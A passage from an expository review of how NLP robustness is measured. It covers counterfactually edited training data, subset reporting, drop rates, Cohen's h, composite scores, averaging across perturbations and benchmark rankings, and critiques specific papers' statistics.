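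However, the same workers wrote the training edits and the test edits, under the same instructions, so the grid can't separate a model that relies less on genre from one that has learned how these workers edit. Kaushik and colleagues partly addressed this by also testing on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, which the workers had not edited. BERT scored 5.1, 4.1 and 3.6 points higher on these when half of its 3,400 training reviews were edited than when none were. Across five types of model and the three sources, training on the mixed data gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons. Some of the benefit evidently carries over to new text, but BERT's gain there is only about half its gain on the edited reviews.

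### A second grid, for sentence pairs

Kaushik and colleagues built a similar grid for sentence pairs. Some workers edited only the first sentence and others only the second. These are BERT's results.

| Training pairs | Original pairs | First sentence edited | Second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 3,300 with the first sentence edited | 50.6% | 66.3% | 50.1% |
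| 3,300 with the second sentence edited | 71.9% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| 8,300, original and edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Adding the edited pairs to the original training pairs raised accuracy from 49.6% to 67.1%, averaged over the two edited test sets. Compared with training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, the gain was 20.0 points on the test set where the first sentence had been edited, but only 3.5 points on the one where the second sentence had been edited. BERT scored higher on the latter set when trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs than when trained on any of the edited data.

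If a worker edits the first sentence so that the label changes, a model that uses only the second sentence will give the same answer as before, so it will get the edited pair wrong whenever it got the original right. Kaushik and colleagues trained a small model on only the second sentences of the 500,000 pairs. It scored 69.0% on original pairs, 15.4% on pairs with an edited first sentence and 53.2% on pairs with an edited second sentence. The 20-point gain is therefore good evidence that BERT learned to use both sentences, but the 3.5-point gain is little evidence of this.

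The grid also contains early evidence that narrow training can hurt performance on other kinds of edits. After training on edits to the first sentence, BERT scored 50.1% on edits to the second, lower than when it was trained on half as many ordinary pairs.

### Edited data against the same amount of ordinary data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether the gain on sentence pairs extends to new sources. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary pairs, or on only the 1,700 original pairs. They ran each version 20 times with different settings and tested it on MNLI, whose sentences come from ten sources such as fiction and government reports.

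Training on the counterfactually edited data gave better results than training on the 1,700 original examples, but no better than training on the same amount of ordinary data. A team that compared only the edited data with the originals would have credited counterfactual editing with a gain that came from having more examples. Huang and colleagues suggest that the edited data did no better than ordinary data because it was less varied. It had 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set, because a minimal edit repeats most of the original sentence.

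The edits hurt performance on one subset, an automatically built test that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence. The phrase introduces a negation word but doesn't change the right answer. The model trained on edited data did worse on this test than both other models, even the one trained on a fifth as many examples. Huang and colleagues suspected that the workers' edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

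Joshi and He found that, among pairs with a negation word in the second sentence, contradictions made up a larger share of the edited data than of the ordinary data, presumably because adding "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, training on the edited data lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7%. The edits were designed to remove spurious features, but they strengthened the link between negation words and contradiction. An average over all the test pairs would have largely hidden the resulting drop in accuracy.

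### Edits of a trained and an untrained kind

Joshi and He's main experiment sorted the edits by type. Each training set had 1,400 sentence pairs, either all ordinary, or half ordinary and half edited with one type of edit. The table has one column for each type of edit in the test, and the results are averages over five runs of RoBERTa.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase changes | Number words | Negation | Deletions |
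|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase changes | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Whether a training method appears to improve robustness can depend on the mix of edits in the test set. Training on word swaps raised the score on word swaps by 4.5 points but lowered it by 3 to 6 points on every other type of edit. Training on insertions raised the score on insertions by 4.4 points but lowered it by an average of 6.4 on the other five types. If those five are equally common in a test set, training on insertions will raise the overall score when more than about 59% of the edits are insertions and lower it otherwise.

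The pattern has exceptions. Training on phrase changes, a broad category that overlaps with the others, had mixed effects. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, training on word swaps improved performance on every type of edit by 2 to 12 points.

Joshi and He explain the losses with a simple linear model. Suppose two features both help determine the label, and the workers always reverse the label by changing the first. The second feature then appears equally often with each label in the combined data, just as a film's genre does, so the model learns to give it no weight even though it is useful. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, training with edits is worse than training without them if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal, measured by the squared distance between the averages for the two labels.

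The small range of edit types also helps explain why the benefit depends on the amount of training data. In tests on MNLI, edited pairs beat ordinary ones only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Beyond that, ordinary data kept adding variety while the edits mostly repeated the same few types. Trained on all the edited data, RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MNLI, compared with 73.8% when trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. When Joshi and He held the total at 1,400 and mixed in more types of edit, accuracy on MNLI rose.

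#### Sentiment, sexism and hate speech

Sen and colleagues made a similar comparison for three tasks in 2021. They replaced part of the training data with edited examples, keeping the total the same, and tested BERT on unedited text from the same source and from a new one. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. A label's F1 is high only if the model finds most examples of that label and is usually right when it predicts the label.

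| Task | Same source, ordinary data | Same source, with edits | New source, ordinary data | New source, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

These gains are more convincing than a gain on edited examples, because neither extra data nor a familiar editing style can easily explain them. But they are small for sentiment and hate speech, and each comes with a loss on the original source.

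The gain was larger for sexism, where F1 for the label "sexist" rose from 0.42 to 0.62. Macro F1 is the average of the two labels' F1 scores, so F1 for "not sexist" must have stayed at about 0.70. The model may have become better at recognising sexism, or more likely to label any post sexist. The paper doesn't give the hit rates and false-positive rates needed to distinguish these explanations.

The best type of edit to train on also differed between tasks. About 79% of the edits to sexist posts changed a word for a gender, and training on those worked better than training on other edits. For hate speech, training worked best on an equal mix of edits that changed an identity term and edits that did not.

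Sen and colleagues conclude that models trained with edits hold up as well as the others when a program makes small changes to the test examples, but one subset contradicts this. When the program swapped words for synonyms in the hate speech data, the score of the model trained with edits fell from 0.93 to 0.85, while the other model's score fell only from 0.98 to 0.96.

### Tests that no longer reveal a gap

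A gain means less on a subset that most good models already handle. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) collected 101 pairings of training and test sets from recent papers and fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. For 14 pairings in which the test data came from a different source, at least one model scored over 90% on its usual test and lost no more than 3 points on the new one. Gupta and colleagues advise against using these pairings to study robustness. Their rule is easy to meet, because only one of the 19 models has to pass, and the best of 19 will sometimes pass by luck.

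Models have little room left to improve on sentiment classification. The best score on Kaushik and colleagues' edited film reviews was 94.5%, only 2.1 points below the same model's usual accuracy. The best score was 82.9% on the edited sentence pairs, a gap of 9.2 points, and 49.6% on the hardest part of ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool models.

Finer tests revealed weaknesses that standard accuracy hid. This matters more than the particular scores below, which come from models that are old by 2026 standards. Models that judged whether two questions mean the same thing all scored over 89% on the standard test. Gupta and colleagues then gave them 53 simple checks of single skills, such as handling negation or synonyms, in the style of Ribeiro and colleagues. No model exceeded 95% on even half of the checks, and each scored below 60% on 15% to 35% of them. Larger models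 generally did better, but the improvement levelled off, and on some checks accuracy fell by 10 points from one size to the next larger one. On contrast sets, an 11-billion-parameter model was much less consistent than its accuracy on the original questions would suggest.

Overall scores should also be consistent with subset scores, but some in the study's table of challenge sets are not. Readers can see this only because the table reports both. It gives the best accuracy on HANS as 98.9% overall, but 98.9%, 71.2% and 70.3% on the three parts. No model can score 98.9% overall if none exceeds 72% on two of the parts. For the film-review contrast set, the table gives 99.6% overall, but 99.6% on the originals and 95.7% on the edits. In both cases the overall figure equals the highest score on any part, which suggests that the table repeats that score by mistake.

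### Whether benchmarks agree on the best method

A training method that does well on one benchmark for spurious features can do poorly on another, which suggests that the benchmarks don't measure the same thing. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 training methods, ranked by worst-group accuracy. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, which shows objects in varied settings. Across all the methods, the two benchmarks' scores were negatively correlated.

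Bell and colleagues then asked which of eight benchmarks are valid, and set three conditions:

- An ordinarily trained model must do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods must get different scores.
- The benchmark must agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones.

The last condition needs a measure of similarity, for which they use a statistic called K. They train one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on examples from small groups, which discourages it from using the spurious feature. They then compare how much probability each gives to the right answers in the worst group:

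K = ln [P(right answers | reweighted model) ÷ P(right answers | ordinary model)]

A K of 1 means the reweighted model gives the right answers about 2.7 times as much probability, so the spurious feature is a large part of what makes the task hard. A K near zero means discouraging the use of that feature hardly helps. The spreads in the table are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows, and higher values are better.

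| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds (birds) | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments (text) | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| ImageNetBG (objects) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI (text) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG fails all three conditions. MultiNLI, another name for MNLI, fails only the last, but that verdict is less reliable than it looks because most of the benchmarks in the comparison are image sets. Bell and colleagues calculated K with BERT for text and with an image model for pictures, and they acknowledge that the two sets of values can't be compared. MultiNLI's own K is more informative, since it shows that reweighting did not improve BERT's performance on the worst group.

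They recommend choosing the method that does best on the benchmark whose K is closest to that of the user's data. In a trial on eight datasets, this gave the best or joint best result on five, but by margins of about 1 point or less. On a sixth, it was nearly 8 points worse than the alternative. Choosing the method with the best average across the valid benchmarks gave slightly higher worst-group accuracy across the eight datasets (72.3% compared with 71.8%). The evidence that benchmarks disagree is much stronger than the evidence for choosing a method by matching K.

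Ravuru and Srivastava found the same disagreement between two text benchmarks. The method that raised BERT's accuracy on HANS the most reached a worst-group accuracy of only 64.7% on CivilComments. The best method on CivilComments reached 71.8%, but on sentence pairs it did no better than ordinary training. With ordinary training, RoBERTa beat BERT by 22 points on HANS but trailed it by 3 on CivilComments. The top two methods for BERT on HANS, however, were only 1.2 points apart, and each had a standard deviation of more than 4 points over three runs, so these results don't establish which is better.

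### Results for newer training methods

Most of this work concerns classifiers like BERT. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) studies how spurious features affect three methods of training a language model to be an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good responses. DPO trains it on pairs of a better and a worse response, and KTO on single responses marked good or bad. The researchers planted a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data, then tested Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on broader data. The table gives average accuracy at 10% and then at 90%.

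| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, good answers contain certain words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths, all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents, good answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents, good answers come from late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
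| Documents, the good response is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are relatively robust in maths, and that SFT holds up better on questions about documents. Their conclusion describes the level of accuracy, not how it changed as the pattern spread. SFT improved on both maths tasks and had by far the largest losses on documents. Its 36-point fall in the last row is also a different kind of fall from one caused by a planted date. When nine tenths of the training examples reward "no answer", a model that gives that answer too often has learned the changed mix of right answers in its training data.

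The steadiness of DPO and KTO is hard to interpret because there are no results for the models before this training, or after training on clean data. SFT also made three passes over the data while the other methods made one, and its learning rate was four to seven times theirs. DPO and KTO may have been less affected by the planted patterns partly because they changed the models less. On two further tasks, which involved following instructions, nearly all the scores were close to zero, so they provide no evidence about robustness.

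In two papers from 2026, the gains also depend on which subset is tested. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* tests whether models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters follow a document that contradicts what they have memorised. DPO brought all five models close to a perfect score on questions like those in its training data. It also produced the largest gains on a separate test, CounterFact, but scores there were not close to perfect. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* trained models on edited sentence pairs in several languages. Robustness fell in English but rose noticeably in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, so the English result alone would have given the wrong direction of change for the other three languages.

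Some researchers still report headline gains without the controls that Huang and colleagues used, as Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen do in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (July 2026). They edit product reviews to change the opinion of one feature, such as a laptop's battery, while keeping opinions of the others the same. Adding the edited reviews to the training data raised accuracy on counterfactual pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%, and ordinary accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4%. They give no confidence intervals and no result for training on the same number of extra ordinary reviews instead.

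The paper compares the new method with other ways of making the edits. Simple rewrites by a prompted model gave 5.9 of the 11.8 points. After filtering, 68.9% of the new method's candidate edits remained, compared with 52.7% of the simple rewrites. If both started from the same number of candidates, the new method supplied about 30% more training examples, which could account for part of its lead.

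### What a subset table should contain

The table below uses invented numbers to show how the team that retrained its model to raise its score from 60% to 70% might report its results. "Control" is the same model retrained with an equal number of extra ordinary reviews. The last column gives the difference between the new model and the control, with a 95% interval.

| Edit type | In training? | Reviews | Positive | Before | Control | After | After minus control |
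|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | Yes | 240 | 58% | 60.0% | 62.5% | 79.2% | +16.7 ± 8.0 |
| Inserted phrases | Yes | 120 | 60% | 60.0% | 62.5% | 68.3% | +5.8 ± 12.0 |
| Added sarcasm | No | 80 | 0% | 60.0% | 62.5% | 57.5% | −5.0 ± 15.2 |
| Changed ratings | No | 48 | 67% | 60.4% | 62.5% | 50.0% | −12.5 ± 19.7 |
| All | | 488 | 50% | 60.0% | 62.5% | 70.1% | +7.6 ± 5.9 |

Compared with the control, the ten-point gain shrinks to 7.6 points, all of which comes from swapped words. On the other 248 reviews, the new model scores 1.2 points below the control. Readers can do this calculation, and check that the rows add up to the total, because the subset sizes are reported. The last two rows have wide intervals because their subsets are small, and those intervals are compatible with no change. An accurate summary would be that the model got better at one familiar type of edit, and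 that the test is too small to show what happened on unfamiliar types.

The intervals account only for chance in which reviews were chosen. They treat the two scores as independent, so a paired calculation would usually make them narrower. They leave out differences between training runs, so the team should also retrain both models several times and report the spread in scores.

The label mix matters most in the row for sarcasm. Workers add sarcasm to turn praise into criticism, so every review in that row is negative. A model that has become more likely to answer "positive" will lose accuracy there even if it understands sarcasm as well as before. The team should report accuracy separately for positive and negative reviews, at least for the larger subsets. The mix can also vary between words, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced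 Sampling* (2025) reports the mix for individual phrases. In its training data, every pair with the phrase "nobody is" was a contradiction, while in its contrast set half of them were, so the phrase no longer helps a model guess the label.

The table needs a correction if the team looks at many subsets and then emphasises the best or the worst. If none of 20 independent subsets has really changed, and each difference has a standard error of 5 points, the largest apparent gain will average about 9 points.

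The lowest score among many subsets tends to understate the model's accuracy on that subset. Suppose a model is 70% accurate on each of 16 subsets, and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points. The lowest score will average about 61%. If the team then retrains the model and tests it on new examples from that subset, the score will rise by about 9 points on average even if the retraining did nothing.

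The simplest protection against chance findings is to choose the subsets before looking at the results. If the team tests many subsets, it can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most 0.05 × *k* ÷ *m*, and counts the first *k* results as significant. If the tests are independent, no more than 5% of the findings will be false on average. Ravuru and Srivastava applied this procedure when searching for spurious cues, and kept a cue only if its link with the label also appeared in a separate part of the data. The team can similarly split its test set and use one half to find the subsets where the model changed most and the other half to measure the change.

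## What single robustness scores hide

The team could condense its table of edit types into one number in several ways. If every review counts equally, the model gained ten points. If every type of edit counts equally, it gained less than four, because its largest gain was on swapped words, which made up nearly half the reviews. If only the type with the lowest accuracy counts, it lost ten points. All three calculations are correct, so whether the retraining looks like a success depends on which one the team chooses.

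### Dividing the drop by the starting accuracy

The performance drop rate expresses a loss as a fraction of the accuracy before the alteration:

performance drop rate = 1 − (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

The team's model scored 90% on original reviews and 60% on edited ones, a drop rate of 33%. After retraining, it scored 90% and 70%, a drop rate of 22%. But the rate can also fall when a model gets worse. If retraining had lowered accuracy to 80% on the originals and left it at 60% on the edited reviews, the rate would have fallen to 25%.

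We divide the loss by the starting score because weak models have fewer points to lose. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on MMLU questions in which a language model had replaced words with synonyms. GPT-OSS-120b lost 9.7 points from a starting score of 86.1%, and Llama 3.2 3B lost 7.0 points from 58.0%. The smaller model lost fewer points but a slightly larger fraction of its score (12.1% compared with 11.3%). Guessing earns about 25% on these four-option questions, and if we subtract that from the starting scores first, the losses are 21% for Llama and 16% for GPT-OSS-120b. Kostić and colleagues measured losses in points and found that larger models lost more on MMLU, but the smallest models were already scoring close to the guessing rate.

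Dividing a model's loss by its starting score magnifies small differences when starting scores are low. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks for AI agents, APEX-Agents (banking, consulting and law) and Toolathlon (work with software tools). It then altered the tasks by removing information the agent needed, adding irrelevant information or making some information wrong. On the altered Toolathlon tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 7.1%. GLM-5.2 had solved four of the 25 unaltered tasks and Qwen3.8-Max three, so GLM-5.2 lost 55.6% of its starting score and Qwen3.8-Max lost 40.8%. GLM-5.2 looks less robust only because it solved one more unaltered task.

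The drop rate has worse problems when researchers calculate it for each question and then average the results. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out that a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 has a drop rate of 0.875, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 has a rate of −7. A test with one question of each kind would have an average rate of about −3, which looks like a huge improvement even though average accuracy hasn't changed. If a question's starting score is zero and its later score isn't, the rate is undefined, and researchers leave the question out.

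In Ackerman and colleagues' data, the missing questions matter more than the lopsided scale. Each model answered the original question once, so its starting score was 0 or 1, and a rate of −7 could not occur. But the average rate left out every question that a model got wrong at first and right in some other wording. For example, Llama 2 13B wrongly said that the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous, but answered correctly when the question was in capitals. Without such cases, the average rate can never show an improvement, even if the rewording raised accuracy overall.

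### Cohen's h

Ackerman and colleagues propose replacing the drop rate with Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 × arcsin(√score after) − 2 × arcsin(√score before)

They divide it by π so that it ranges from −1 to 1. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 then gives −0.5, a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives +0.5, and the measure still works when the starting score is zero.

Averaging the signed values lets gains and losses cancel, as in net change, while averaging the absolute values measures movement in either direction, as instability does. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, rewording lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 37% to 33%. The signed average was −0.04 and the absolute average was 0.15, so losses contributed about 0.095 and gains about 0.055. Flan-UL2 started at 97% accuracy on BoolQ, and its averages were −0.04 and 0.04. Nearly all of its changes were losses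 because it had almost no wrong answers to correct.

Cohen's h gives two changes the same value when they are equally easy to detect statistically. Differences near 0 or 1 are easier to detect, so a fall in accuracy from 1.0 to 0.8 counts as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.36. That is reasonable for a significance test, but the second fall adds more than twice as many wrong answers, which matters more to a user who cares about them. The conventional size labels are only rules of thumb. If a model gets the original question right and misses one of five rewordings, h is −0.295, which counts as a "large" effect.

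The measure also works only for proportions, not for scores on a continuous scale such as the quality of a summary. If each question has only one altered version, h is always −1, 0 or 1. The signed average is then the change in accuracy and the absolute average is the share of questions whose result flipped, so both are easier to understand under those names.

### Composites and their weights

Some researchers add several measures together. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can*, tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on questions that require reasoning about time. They altered the questions in five ways, such as shuffling words or adding distractors, and calculated

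robustness = 0.3 × (1 − drop in exact-match accuracy) + 0.3 × (1 − drop in matching reasoning) + 0.2 × similarity of meaning + 0.2 × similarity of reasoning

The composite score stayed between 0.731 and 0.742 for all five alterations, which Sahoo and colleagues describe as moderate resilience. But a model gets 0.6 if its accuracy and reasoning don't drop, before the similarity terms are added. This model's exact-match accuracy was 1.1% on the original questions and between 0.9% and 1.3% on the altered ones. If it had got every altered question wrong, its score would have fallen by only about 0.003. The composite score also makes a mistake in the paper's text harder to notice. Sahoo and colleagues write that distractors caused the sharpest decline in accuracy, but in their table accuracy rose from 1.1% to 1.3% with distractors.

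Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, use a composite to compare ways of training models to write stable summaries when the article contains typos, synonyms or paraphrases:

risk = 0.8 × change in meaning + 0.1 × performance drop rate + 0.1 × edit rate

The table compares S²R² with an older method, SMART, on XSum, a set of news articles. The drop rate is an absolute value based on the summary's word overlap with a reference summary. The edit rate is the share of words in the summary that change. Lower risk is better. The last row is recalculated with equal weights.

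| | S²R² | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Change in meaning | 0.2141 | 0.2220 |
| Performance drop rate | 0.0185 | 0.0125 |
| Edit rate | 0.4883 | 0.4349 |
| Risk with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2219 | 0.2223 |
| Risk with equal weights | 0.2403 | 0.2231 |

S²R² leads by 0.0004 with the published weights but trails clearly with equal weights. If the other two measures split the remaining weight equally, S²R² falls behind when the weight on meaning is below about 0.79.

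Li and colleagues give meaning the largest weight because their method is designed to preserve it. They call the score heuristic and accept that other combinations are possible. But a method's purpose is a poor reason for choosing the weights used to compare it with its rivals. The needs of the people who use the summaries would be a better reason, for instance if a changed meaning is eight times as bad for them as a reworded sentence. Even then, each measure's effect on the score would also depend on how large its values are. Drop rate and edit rate both have a weight of 0.1, but the edit rate contributes 0.049 to S²R²'s risk on XSum and the drop rate only 0.002, because edit rates are much larger.

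As with the stability measures, a model that ignores its input and writes the same summary for every article gets a perfect score, a risk of zero. On medical articles, a T5 model trained with S²R² had drop rates of 32% for typos and 16% for synonyms, compared with 5% and 1% for SMART, yet its risk was less than half of SMART's because its summaries changed less. Li and colleagues suggest that some of the lost overlap with the reference summaries may be harmless rephrasing. Their table leaves out this model's drop rate for paraphrases, but its risk implies an average of about 81% over the three alterations. Since no drop can exceed 100%, the average could be at most 49%. Either the published risk is wrong, or paraphrasing at least tripled the overlap and the formula counted that rise as a risk.

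### Averages over different alterations

An average over several alterations can make two models with different weaknesses look alike. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the prompts of common benchmarks in ways that should not affect the answer. Word-level changes include typos and extra spaces, padding puts characters such as quotation marks or newlines around the prompt, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases. The table shows the average drop in score across six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points.

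| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 |

GPT-5's and Llama's averages differ by about half a point. But padding lowered Llama's score by more than ten points and hardly affected GPT-5's, while paraphrases lowered GPT-5's score by nearly six points and did not lower Llama's. On this evidence, a company whose software wraps users' questions in quotation marks should prefer GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figures may overstate how sensitive it is to these changes in ordinary use.

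Kostić and colleagues found a similar contrast between kinds of rewording. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7.72 points on average, while rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.64. Averaging the two into a single drop of about 4.7 points would hide this difference. They conclude that models depend more on surface wording than on grammar. However, some of the synonyms may have made the questions harder. In their example, the right answer to a question about Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities".

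Averaging robustness scores across benchmarks can hide which model is more robust on each one and which alterations do the most harm. In *AgentPerturb*, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both solved 64% of the unaltered APEX-Agents tasks. When the tasks were altered, Hunyuan-3-High fell to 54.1% and Qwen3.8-Max to 36.4%, a drop almost three times as large. The exact ratio is uncertain because each model's 300 altered runs were variants of only 25 tasks. On Toolathlon, Hunyuan-3-High lost the larger fraction of its score (48.1% compared with 40.8%). Several kinds of alteration did similar damage on APEX-Agents, while on Toolathlon removing information from the user's request did by far the most.

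Success rates can also hide the extra tokens a model uses after an alteration. On the tasks that Hunyuan-3-High still solved, its mean token count rose by 73%. The median barely changed, so a small number of very long runs caused the increase.

An average that counts every question equally gives the most influence to the subject with the most questions. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, examined 19 benchmarks and found that removing questions from overrepresented subjects changed the overall scores considerably on the less balanced ones. They recommend publishing a measure of balance beside the average. Counting datasets equally, as *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) does, prevents a large dataset from dominating but gives each question in a small dataset more influence than each question in a large one.

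Averaging over questions before comparing templates can also hide instability. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* distinguishes variation between prompt templates from variation within a single question. If a model answers one question correctly only with template A and another only with template B, both templates have 50% accuracy and appear interchangeable, even though the template determines whether each answer is correct.

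Romanou and colleagues try to capture this dependence as a share. They divide the variance in a model's right and wrong answers into a part due to differences between questions and a part due to different prompts for the same question:

brittleness = variance within questions ÷ total variance

Brittleness, the share of total variance that occurs within questions, was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. It has the same weakness as the drop rate, because its denominator depends on accuracy. If a model's accuracy is *a*, the total variance is *a*(1 − *a*). Suppose one model is 50% accurate with a variance within questions of 0.05, and another is 90% accurate with a variance of 0.045. The first has a brittleness of 20% and the second 50%, even though the second is more accurate and varies slightly less with the prompt.

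### The largest of several noisy drops

Reporting the largest drop keeps mild alterations from diluting harmful ones. But chance inflates the largest drop, just as it lowers the worst score among many subsets, and this inflation grows with the number of alterations. It affects the Brittlebench figures above because each uses the most harmful alteration in its group and each model ran only once.

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a competition to predict how robust a model's answers to maths problems are, labels answers by the largest drop in accuracy when a problem is altered. According to *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), the organisers measure a model's accuracy on a problem and on seven families of altered versions, such as rewordings, typos and added distractions. They consider only problems with perfect accuracy before alteration. They label an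 answer "robust" if the largest drop is at most 0.10 and "spurious" if it is at least 0.25, and leave cases in between unlabelled.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.9 on a problem and on all seven families, so the alterations have no effect, and the tester takes ten samples of each. The chance of seven or fewer right answers in any one family is about 7%. If this happens in at least one of the seven families, the answer counts as spurious, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.93⁷, or about 40%. The answer has only about a 12% chance of counting as robust. The largest drop averages 0.24, although the true drop is zero. About 0.10 of that comes from admitting only problems where the model happened to get all ten samples of the original right, and the rest comes from choosing the worst family. More samples would help a great deal, since with 100 per family, a measured accuracy of 0.75 would be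 five standard deviations below the true one.

Reporting only the largest drop also hides which alteration caused it. Six of the seven families of alterations leave the right answer unchanged. The seventh adds a premise that contradicts the problem, so the correct response is that no solution exists. Ishraq and colleagues found that this family most often determined the label in a small sample of olympiad problems, whereas moving the problem to a different subject area determined most labels on easier problems. A "spurious" label can therefore mean that a model failed to identify a contradiction or that it did worse when the subject area changed. This may explain why a predictor that did well on the olympiad problems did worse than chance on the easier ones.

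Even a correct maximum covers only the test examples and their altered versions. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) took sentences from film reviews on which swapping in a synonym, such as "movie" for "film", did not change a model's prediction. They then altered a few other words and tried the same swap again. For about 96% of test examples, they found a neighbouring sentence where the swap did change the prediction, after altering 1.3 words on average. This was true even of models trained to resist such swaps.

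The search looked for the most vulnerable neighbour, so the 96% doesn't mean that most neighbours are vulnerable. Some of the synonyms are also doubtful, such as "unhealthy" for "bad" in a description of a school musical. The models were small and are now old, but it is still true that a model can be stable on every example in a test set and unstable on sentences that differ from them by a word or two.

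### When alterations change the ranking

Many people use benchmarks only to find out which model is better, so a drop matters to them only if it changes the ranking. Romanou and colleagues found that a single alteration changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure includes any swap, even between two models with almost the same score. If two neighbours out of six swap places, the rank correlation is still 0.94. Padding with quotation marks or newlines changed the ranking more, lowering the rank correlation to between 0.63 and 0.67 when the prompt contained no worked examples.

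Kostić and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that switch. The 23 models form 253 pairs. On MMLU, τ was 0.98 after word changes and 0.99 after sentence changes, so only one to three pairs switched. On SQuAD, τ was 0.93 and 0.87, and on AMEGA, a test of clinical questions, it was 0.89 and 0.87. A τ of 0.87 means about 16 pairs switched.

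Scores fell sharply on MMLU, but the ranking hardly changed because most models lost similar amounts. Kostić and colleagues conclude that rankings are fragile on complex tasks, but test size may explain part of the difference. They used nearly 16,000 questions for MMLU, 1,000 for SQuAD and 135 for AMEGA. With fewer questions, chance affects scores more, so models with similar scores swap ranks more easily. GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD after word changes, although its score dropped only about half a point more than average.

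Some changes in rank are too large to dismiss. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best score of the ten models on the unaltered APEX-Agents tasks (88.0%) but only the seventh best on the altered ones (47.0%). Anyone choosing a model for an office with outdated documents and incomplete requests would need the second score.

### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

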